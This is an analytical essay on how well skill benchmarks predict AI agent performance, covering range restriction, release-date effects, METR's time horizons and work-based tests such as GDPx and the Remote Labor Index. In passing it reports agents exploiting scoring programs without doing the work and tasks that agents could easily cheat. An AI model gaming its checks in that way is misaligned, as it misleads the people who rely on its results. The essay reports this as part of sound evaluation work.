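Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reached a much more negative conclusion about general tests. They studied base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. They compared these models' scores on MMLU, a coding test and a school mathematics test with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench scores differed by as much as 30 points. The results were similar for the other two tests, and the researchers described the correlations as weak.

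The further training explains some of this, since developers can put very different amounts of effort into making a base model a good agent. But we should also expect a weak correlation among models whose MMLU scores are only two points apart, because of the same range restriction as in the hiring studies.

Suppose skill scores and agent scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models. Skill scores then account for 0.9², or 0.81, of the variance in agent scores, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.19. Now suppose a study includes only models whose skill scores are 0.3 times as spread out. Variance scales with the square of the spread, so the part that skill accounts for shrinks to 0.3² × 0.81, or 0.073, while the other part stays at 0.19. Skill now accounts for 0.073 out of 0.263, or 28% of the variance, and the correlation falls to the square root of 0.28, or 0.53.

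In general, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the new spread divided by the old one. With u above 1, this is the formula behind the corrections in the hiring studies.

| Correlation across all models | Half the spread | 0.3 of the spread | 0.1 of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere. Benchmark scores don't quite meet either assumption because they bunch up near the maximum, so the table is only a rough guide. It can still explain why GPQA and Terminal-Bench show no clear link among the five leading models in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Their GPQA scores span 3.4 points, compared with 68 points for the full list of models at Vals AI. If the spread shrinks in the same proportion, a correlation of 0.9 across the full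 list falls to about 0.1 among the five.

Range restriction weakens the correlation without making the test less accurate for any one model. The regression line and the scatter around it stay the same, but the models are so close together on the line that their order depends on the scatter. This is a problem for buyers, who usually choose from a shortlist of similar models, where the correlation is weakest, rather than between models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

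A different kind of test can restore some of the spread. Qin and colleagues wrote 5,982 questions based on records of agent work and similar material, such as software instructions and bug reports. A model answers each question in a single step, by choosing an option or completing a text, although some questions include a very long record of an agent's earlier steps. In one type, a base model sees the first steps of a successful bug repair and chooses the best plan for the next step from several options. In another, it must write the next command. Qin and colleagues report that scores on these questions closely follow the finished models' agent performance. Single-step questions with known answers can therefore predict agent scores better than MMLU does if they cover what agents have to do.

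### Models that are better on paper and worse at the job

Some differences between models are too consistent to be explained by a narrow range of scores. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on skill tests and on banking tasks from τ²-Bench, where an agent must follow the bank's rules while dealing with a customer. They gave each model seven skill scores from tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also graded the records of the banking tasks for seven kinds of behaviour, including planning, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

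The study tested the predictions by leaving out all the models from one developer's family at a time, which is stricter than leaving out single models, as PACE did. The skill scores predicted each of the seven behaviours better than guessing the average. But some families did consistently better or worse than predicted. The Claude models tended to do better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

| Score out of 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
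|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions) | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| Combining information from long texts (LongBench v2) | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| Choosing the next action in banking tasks | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| Recovering from errors in banking tasks | 40.7 | 58.3 |
| Knowing when to stop in banking tasks | 31.8 | 48.2 |

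Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven skills, including the four that the table leaves out, but lower on all seven behaviours. The differences between predicted and actual behaviour also stayed much the same across different subsets of the banking tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that some developers train their models to be better agents than you would expect from their skill scores.

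Adding the behaviour scores to the skill scores made predictions of success on the banking tasks substantially more accurate. But Guo and colleagues took the behaviour scores from the same runs as the task results, so anyone with the records needed to grade the behaviour already knows how well the model did. The behaviour scores are therefore more useful for finding out why a model failed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

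A study of how well models understand long texts shows how much the details of an agent test can matter. An agent accumulates a long record of instructions, tool results and its own earlier steps, so a test of understanding long texts ought to be relevant to its performance. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave ten models three such tests, each with all the information in the prompt, and compared the results with the same models' performance on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. For each task, the agent had the tools for every kind of task and had to work out which ones it needed.

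The correlations were consistently weak, apart from a moderate one between one of the long-text tests and the reasoning tasks. However, they were calculated from the sizes of the gaps between pairs of models, ignoring which model was ahead. Two tests can therefore appear to agree even if they rank the models in opposite orders, so the result is weak evidence about whether rankings on one test predict rankings on the other.

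In the average scores that Li and colleagues published, the rank correlation between the long-text tests and the agent tasks is 0.37 when the agents have all the tools at once. It rises to 0.75 when each task is run in its usual set-up, with only the tools designed for it. With ten models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for a rank correlation above about 0.65, so it could explain the 0.37 but probably not the 0.75.

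The agent tasks were the same in the usual set-up and the one with a larger set of tools, but the two sets of results have a rank correlation of only 0.73. The long-text tests therefore predicted the usual agent results about as well as the agent results with more tools did. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the long-text tests, fourth on the agent tasks in the usual set-up and sixth with all the tools available. Much of its fall came from questions about mathematical information in long documents, where its score dropped from 61% to 24%.

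### When agent tests fail to predict each other

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), a study led by IBM researchers, covers a contest with 149 teams on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. Teams competed on 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks involving unfamiliar types of equipment. The correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13.

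In the planning track, where teams could change only how the agent planned its work, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69. In the execution track, where teams could change only how the agent carried out a given plan, the correlation was −0.13. The team that led the public execution ranking fell from 73% on the public tasks to 45% on the hidden ones, equivalent to going from eight of 11 tasks to five.

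Both sets of scores come from agent tasks, so this result has no direct bearing on skill tests. It also doesn't compare models, because every team had to use Llama 3 70B. The contest ranked the instructions and software that the teams built around the model.

The correlation is also very uncertain. Although 149 teams registered, only 13 execution entries went on to the hidden tasks, and those 13 had only five different public scores. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) put the range for the true correlation at roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and treat the result as suggestive only. They still argue that benchmark designers should report how well a ranking carries over to new tasks. The contest illustrates why, since eleven tasks, however realistic, were too few to tell the entries apart.

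Larger tests show stronger correlations. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares the rankings of 24 entries on public and held-out tasks and finds a Kendall's tau of 0.88, which means that the two rankings put about 94% of pairs in the same order.

Agreement between agent benchmarks is more variable. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 for benchmarks of all kinds, which falls within that range. An agent benchmark therefore does not necessarily predict performance on another agent task better than a skill test does.

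### The effect of release dates

The high correlations don't necessarily show that the skills are related. Developers improve their models at almost everything from year to year, so new models will tend to score higher than old ones on any two tests, even if the tests measure unrelated skills.

Scores on tests of two unrelated skills can be correlated because both skills improve steadily over time. In a simple example, a model's score on each test is the trend at its release date plus random variation that is independent between the tests. If the trend spreads the scores three times as widely as the random variation does, the correlation between the tests is 3²/(3² + 1²), or 0.9, across all the models, but zero among models released in the same month.

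A correlation of 0.9 across models from many years could therefore mean that the skills are connected, or only that both improved over time. If they are connected, the correlation among similar models will be weaker but still positive, like the 0.53 in the range-restriction example. If they only improved over the same period, there will be no correlation among models of the same age.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from METR's.

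For some purposes the cause of the correlation doesn't matter. Someone choosing between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 will make the right choice using either GPQA scores or release dates. The score is useful only if it gives information that the release date doesn't.

PACE is better evidence on this point than the correlations across all benchmarks, because its 14 models came out within about seven months, between mid-2025 and early 2026. But the leading models gain about eight index points in seven months at the current pace, so release dates could still explain part of the result. Predicting the agent scores from release dates alone would show how much. The banking study compares only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, but they are from the same year, and the one with the better exam results was the worse agent.

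This helps reconcile the positive and negative findings. Across generations of models, differences in ability and release date both raise the correlation between skill-test scores and agent performance. Models released around the same time with similar scores differ little in ability, so their ranking as agents depends heavily on how each developer trained its model to act as an agent.

### Why a ranking doesn't show how much better a model is

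Even a test that ranks every model correctly may not show how far apart they are. Equal gaps in test scores don't necessarily reflect equal gaps in ability, whereas a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. A harder or easier set of questions would have produced a different ratio.

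The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to solve this problem. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. But this depends on the S-shaped curve that the formula assumes for every benchmark, on which an improvement from 50% to 73% is equal to one from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the published scores about as well and keep the models in almost the same order, but widen some of the gaps between them and narrow others.

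The choice of tests also affects the index. Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, often in areas where developers are making rapid progress. If many new tests of multi-step reasoning enter the index just as developers start to train for it, the index can rise faster even if progress in other areas doesn't speed up.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but whether progress looks explosive or steady still depends on whether it is measured in hours or in doublings. METR estimated the 50% time horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase of about 7 hours is larger than the gain from all earlier AI progress, but it is only a little more than one doubling in a long series.

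None of this affects rank prediction, since stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models. Level prediction doesn't strictly require equal steps, because a tester can fit a curve to the results of existing models, as the regression in PACE does for agent benchmarks. But the curve may not hold for models stronger than those used to fit it, or for agents that use different software.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* includes a test of this kind on eight agent benchmarks and finds that predicted rankings are more reliable than predicted scores. In one case, on the Online Mind2Web benchmark, the predicted ranking had a correlation above 0.90 with the real one, even though the predicted scores were less accurate than giving every agent the average score.

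## METR's time horizons: scoring models by the length of the tasks they finish

A benchmark score of 70% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. METR's time horizon instead expresses performance as a length of time. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should finish about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours. This predicts the agent's level of performance in a familiar unit, but only for METR's collection. Most of the argument over time horizons is about how well the prediction holds for other work.

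### How METR calculates a horizon

For the original study, in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks that vary widely in how long they take a person. Sixty-six were single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Another 97, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, took between one minute and about 30 hours. The last seven were machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing share trades run about 30 times faster.

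Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted the longer tasks in the same software environment as the agents, and METR's own staff did the single-step tasks. METR paid the professionals bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives two hours if one person took one hour and another took four. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable successful attempt, so they estimated the length themselves.

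Kwa and colleagues then ran each model as an agent about eight times on every task, with the same tools the people had. A program scored the results. Some tasks earn partial credit, so the researchers set a pass mark at human performance and counted anything lower as a failure. METR now does six runs per task, and its staff also review suspicious runs for cases where the agent exploited the scoring program without doing the work.

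The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but METR bases difficulty on how long people took rather than on the models' scores.

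The formula is easier to use when written as odds. The chance of success divided by the chance of failure is (h/t)^β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (59/15)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, the odds are about equal to the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. A two-hour task is about twice as long as that horizon, so the odds are about 1 to 2 and the model should succeed about 33% of the time. It should succeed 92% of the time on a five-minute task and 11% of the time on an eight-hour task.

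METR uses the time horizon to measure how hard a task is, though people often take it to be the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining short tasks doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

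In the original study, tasks that took humans longer were generally harder for models. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. After Kwa and colleagues adjusted for this time, the models' results still had an average correlation of 0.40 with each other, so the models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

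### From one hour to 27 hours

The original study covered 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Their 50% horizons doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249), falling close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. The 80% horizons doubled at the same pace. Extending the 50% line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

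In January 2026 METR revised its task collection, bringing the total to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

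The revision is a useful experiment in its own right, because METR scored some of the same models on both collections.

| Model | Original tasks, 50% horizon in minutes | Revised tasks, 50% horizon in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
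| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models stayed in the same order on the new tasks, but the gaps between their horizons changed considerably. Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's on the old tasks and one and a half times as long on the new ones. Progress looked faster on the new tasks because the weak models' horizons got shorter and the strong models' got longer. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If so, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

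METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, which changed the measured horizons of some models. On the same original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. This difference is a matter of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, so a horizon describes a model together with the software that runs it.

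By the spring of 2026, the revised collection was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's time-horizon chart, the most famous chart in AI, might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The fitting method needs failures as well as successes, because without failures the data can't show where the curve falls to a 50% success rate.

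The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. All the human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours.

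METR published its next round, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. It added harder tasks with checkable answers and found time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

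The original trend line was therefore too low. At a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach a working month in about September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. Both calculations treat the old and new tasks as one scale, which the January revision gives some reason to doubt, but a change of tasks that size couldn't account for the fourfold difference between seven and 27 hours.

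### Tasks that need judgment

A program can score all the tasks described so far. The November update also includes tasks that require judgment, which METR chose because they bear on whether AI could take over AI research. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

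A model that designs an evaluation has to write the questions instead of answering them. It can produce a plausible set of tasks and a marking scheme that test something nobody needs to measure, or that an agent could pass by a trick. Question-answering tests, however hard, don't check whether a model avoids these mistakes.

The models may have some ability here even though no design was judged "useful", because a design that METR would almost have adopted fails that test just as a hopeless one does. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which is compatible with no design having passed yet. The judges also build evaluations for a living and may be hard to please. To interpret the result fully, we would want to know how many designs by human applicants or junior staff the same judges would call useful.

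The philosophy task includes a human comparison, so strict marking can't explain the shortfall. Its weakness is that there is no answer key for the quality of a philosophical argument. Any standard must come from somebody's judgment, and a model that disagrees with that judgment loses marks whether or not its disagreement is justified.

The way models are trained may explain the gap. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take years to become clear. Models should therefore be strongest on the kind of task that is easiest to put in a benchmark, and a 27-hour horizon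 on checkable tasks would be a poor predictor of how they will do on a 27-hour job that depends on judgment.

MIT Technology Review interviewed the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor about the update. He welcomed the more creative evaluations, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### How much the tasks resemble real work

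People use METR's time-horizon chart to argue that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers or threaten humanity's survival. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about either. One of his two main complaints is that the tasks are contrived.

METR agrees about the facts. Its researchers listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes from that list. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgments. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few require using a limited resource carefully. Very few punish mistakes, whereas an accountant who files a wrong tax return can't fix it simply by running a program again.

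METR disputes how much follows from this, and it has tried to measure the effect. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work messy, including a novel situation, a limited resource and the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each of the longer tasks one point for every property it had. The average was 3.2 points, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

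Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would suggest. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by roughly 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. But models improved equally quickly on messy and clean tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the collection.

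This is a good answer to anyone who thinks benchmark progress stops as soon as tasks get messy, but a weaker one to Witkin, because even the "messy" half of METR's collection is tidy compared with most jobs. Neither the trend nor the slope the researchers fitted can show how agents do on tasks with 12 messiness points, because the tasks behind them have at most 8.

METR's other evidence comes from a small set of real problems in its own software, which the researchers had different people fix. Outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A maintainer may remember a similar bug, know where in the code to look and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair, while a contractor has to find this out or work without it.

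The agents' results on these problems fitted the benchmark's curves when the researchers measured each problem by how long contractors took, but fell below the curves when they used the maintainers' times. The time horizon therefore roughly predicted how often the agents would succeed outside the benchmark, on work that someone unfamiliar with the project might do. This was a weak test because the set of problems was small, but few benchmarks have passed any test of this kind.

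The contractors' delay matters a great deal to an employer. If the same ratios apply, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours in contractor time has an even chance of finishing a job that would take an experienced member of staff between 1.5 hours (dividing by 18) and 5.4 hours (dividing by 5). Whether the ratios do apply is disputed. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* expected the gap between newcomers and insiders to shrink as tasks get longer, presumably because a newcomer on a long job has time to learn the project. One of them still thought that the 2025 horizons, which were around an hour, needed a substantial discount.

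A constant discount divides every horizon by the same number, which delays forecast milestones but doesn't change the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a fivefold discount delays any milestone by about eight months, and an eighteenfold discount by 15 months.

The kind of work may matter more than messiness or familiarity. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields it found similar exponential growth but quite different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with a horizon of a day on programming tasks might have a horizon of only minutes in another occupation. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

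Witkin is therefore right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. But he goes too far in his stronger claim that it is hard to say what of substance the chart tells us. It shows large, fast improvement at self-contained technical tasks, and the limited evidence from messier tasks and real software problems also shows improvement, though at a lower level of performance.

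### How far to trust the human times

Witkin also objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. Every horizon is a number of human hours, so if these people were unusual, the measure is too.

The sample is small, with METR using 286 of about 460 attempts at tasks between one minute and 30 hours long. These were spread over 76 tasks, or fewer than four attempts per task. The people sampled also weren't typical of the workforce, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR's own staff timed the single steps. But METR accurately describes them as skilled professionals in the relevant fields, which is a reasonable group to choose for a measure based on expert time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* mentions that one of the paper's authors has publicly explained why he thinks the main findings withstand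 the criticism of its methods.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can test how much its results depend on the human completion times. LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) did this in late November in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and noted that METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it rests on two attempts or an estimate. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those lengths through to the horizons and doubling times.

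The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or less than about 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon estimates were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, so an error of that size would put the true figure at about 140 or 740 minutes.

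The two results are consistent because a systematic error changes every horizon by the same factor. If all the people METR hired were twice as fast as ordinary professionals, every horizon would be half of what it should be, but the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's would be correct. Even an error by a factor of 2.3 equals little more than four months of progress at the current pace.

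METR's handling of people's failed attempts complicates Witkin's case, because it makes the models look weaker. METR averages only the times of successful attempts. People who would have needed much longer often gave up or ran out of time, so the average leaves out the slowest and makes the tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

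Errors in the recorded times for the harder tasks could change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for them without more data from METR. If METR gave those tasks to its best people, the recorded times are too short. The horizons of strong models, which depend on the hard tasks, would then be too low compared with those of weak models, and progress would be faster than the published estimate. If the recorded times were too long instead, progress would be slower than the estimate.

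Kwa and colleagues found an error of this sort when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each repair would take. The horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days over the same period on METR's own tasks. The researchers traced at least part of the difference to the annotators, who had underestimated the time needed for the easiest repairs in particular. That lowered the weaker models' horizons and made the growth look steeper. The times for METR's own long tasks could have similar errors, since 26 of the 31 longest in the January collection were estimated.

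Doublings of the time horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability, even if the human times are measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly does rise this way, but it barely increases between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a modest improvement, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. So although METR's chart shows steady doublings, ability may have grown slowly for a period and faster later.

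### What long tasks add to component scores

The shortest tasks in METR's collection amount to a small component-skill test. They are single steps, some of them multiple-choice, that test knowledge a programmer needs but don't require the model to act as an agent. These tasks distinguished between models from 2019 to 2022. GPT-3 could do some of them but failed every task longer than a minute. The long tasks distinguish between later models, and on them Claude Opus 4.5 has more than five times the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

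The long tasks also reveal failures that don't show up on short questions. Kwa and colleagues labelled 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 with the main cause of each failure.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
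| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Only about a fifth of the failures in either column came from the kind of mistake that a reasoning test like GPQA would pick up. The biggest change between the two models was that o1 had almost stopped repeating failed actions, which exam questions couldn't have shown. These models are old and the samples are small, so the proportions may well be different today.

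Long tasks don't separate similar models as clearly as the published horizons suggest. In January, the confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes and the one for Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729, so they overlapped for most of their length. The order of the two models is more certain than this overlap suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection, and an unusually easy set raises both horizons together. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

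A horizon is also closer to an ordinary test score than the hours and minutes imply. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the models' plain accuracy on METR's main set of tasks is enough to predict the exponential trend. If a collection's tasks run from one minute to about 17 hours and are spread evenly over the ten doublings in between, each doubling of a model's horizon brings roughly another tenth of the tasks within its reach and raises its pass rate by about ten points. A model family that gains ten points every four months, which would look like steady progress on any other benchmark, therefore has a horizon that doubles every four months.

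The exponential is still real, because the human times were measured and the tasks at the top take people far longer than those at the bottom. But the horizon has the usual weaknesses of a benchmark score, and performance at work can be very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. At that time, the best public models had a 50% chance of completing METR's checkable tasks that take people 27 hours.

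## Tests built from professional work, and how the work is graded

METR's tasks come mainly from technical fields, and a program can check most of the answers. Other groups have collected professional tasks, from legal briefs to animated advertisements, and have written marking schemes or hired experts to judge the results. The best scores on four of these tests range from 3% to 75%, although Claude models lead all four. Much of that spread comes from differences in how much of the job a person has done before the model starts and in what the designers count as a pass.

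### Documents supplied, or documents to find

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work products such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The model gets instructions and reference files and returns a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation.

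Experts then compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse. At launch, they rated the leading models' work at least as good on about half of the 220 public tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professional on 48% of slide presentations but only 14% of plain-text tasks. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the graders. If so, the score partly reflects presentation, though the plain-text tasks may also be harder.

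SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx in November 2026 as a successor to GDPval. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that GDPval is badly out of date because agents barely existed when OpenAI designed it. According to Under30CEO's summary, they object that a GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, whereas gathering the details is a large part of most real jobs. In the GDPx finance tasks, the agent works on a mock private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has up to eight hours to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files and use them.

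The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. All the models scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance.

menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that the 12% is an average over three attempts, with all eleven fields weighted equally, and that some fields are marked pass-or-fail while others give partial credit. The figure is therefore not the share of jobs that Opus 5.5 can finish. Because Opus 5.5 scored zero in finance and law, its average in the other nine fields must be just under 15%.

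Models also lost some marks for reasons unrelated to ability. Developers' safety classifiers, which block requests that look dangerous, sometimes stopped models from working on the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. The lower score is relevant to a company whose access to a model's cybersecurity skills is blocked, but not to someone assessing what the model could do without the block.

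The choice of tasks also lowers the scores. Kan and colleagues describe making tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. That is sensible for a test meant to separate the best models, but the tasks in people's jobs aren't chosen because models fail at them.

A model can score very differently on two tests of work in the same field. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, runs APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place with 75.5% and Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Yet Opus 5.5 scores zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks. The difference could come from the number of files to search, the difficulty of the analysis or the strictness of the marking. Rerunning the snack-company deal with the relevant files already picked out would show how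 much of the failure comes from the search.

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, offers some evidence that AI agents struggle to put scattered facts together. Its 91 tasks come from projects that would take weeks, and the agent must work from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlook relevant files or hand in unusable results. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources.

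The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of them. The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much of the low score. But even with partial credit, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks, which suggests that the models also lack the ability to do them well.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, built jointly by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of work that freelancers had already done for clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's designers collected 550 projects from 358 people on the freelance platform Upwork and kept 240, including floor plans, product animations, sound editing and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

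An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the agent's work meets the brief at least as well, to a standard "a reasonable client" would accept. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to six of 240 projects. The current leaders are Opus 5.5 with 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. These rates correspond to 51, 50 and 43 projects, so the top two are one project apart.

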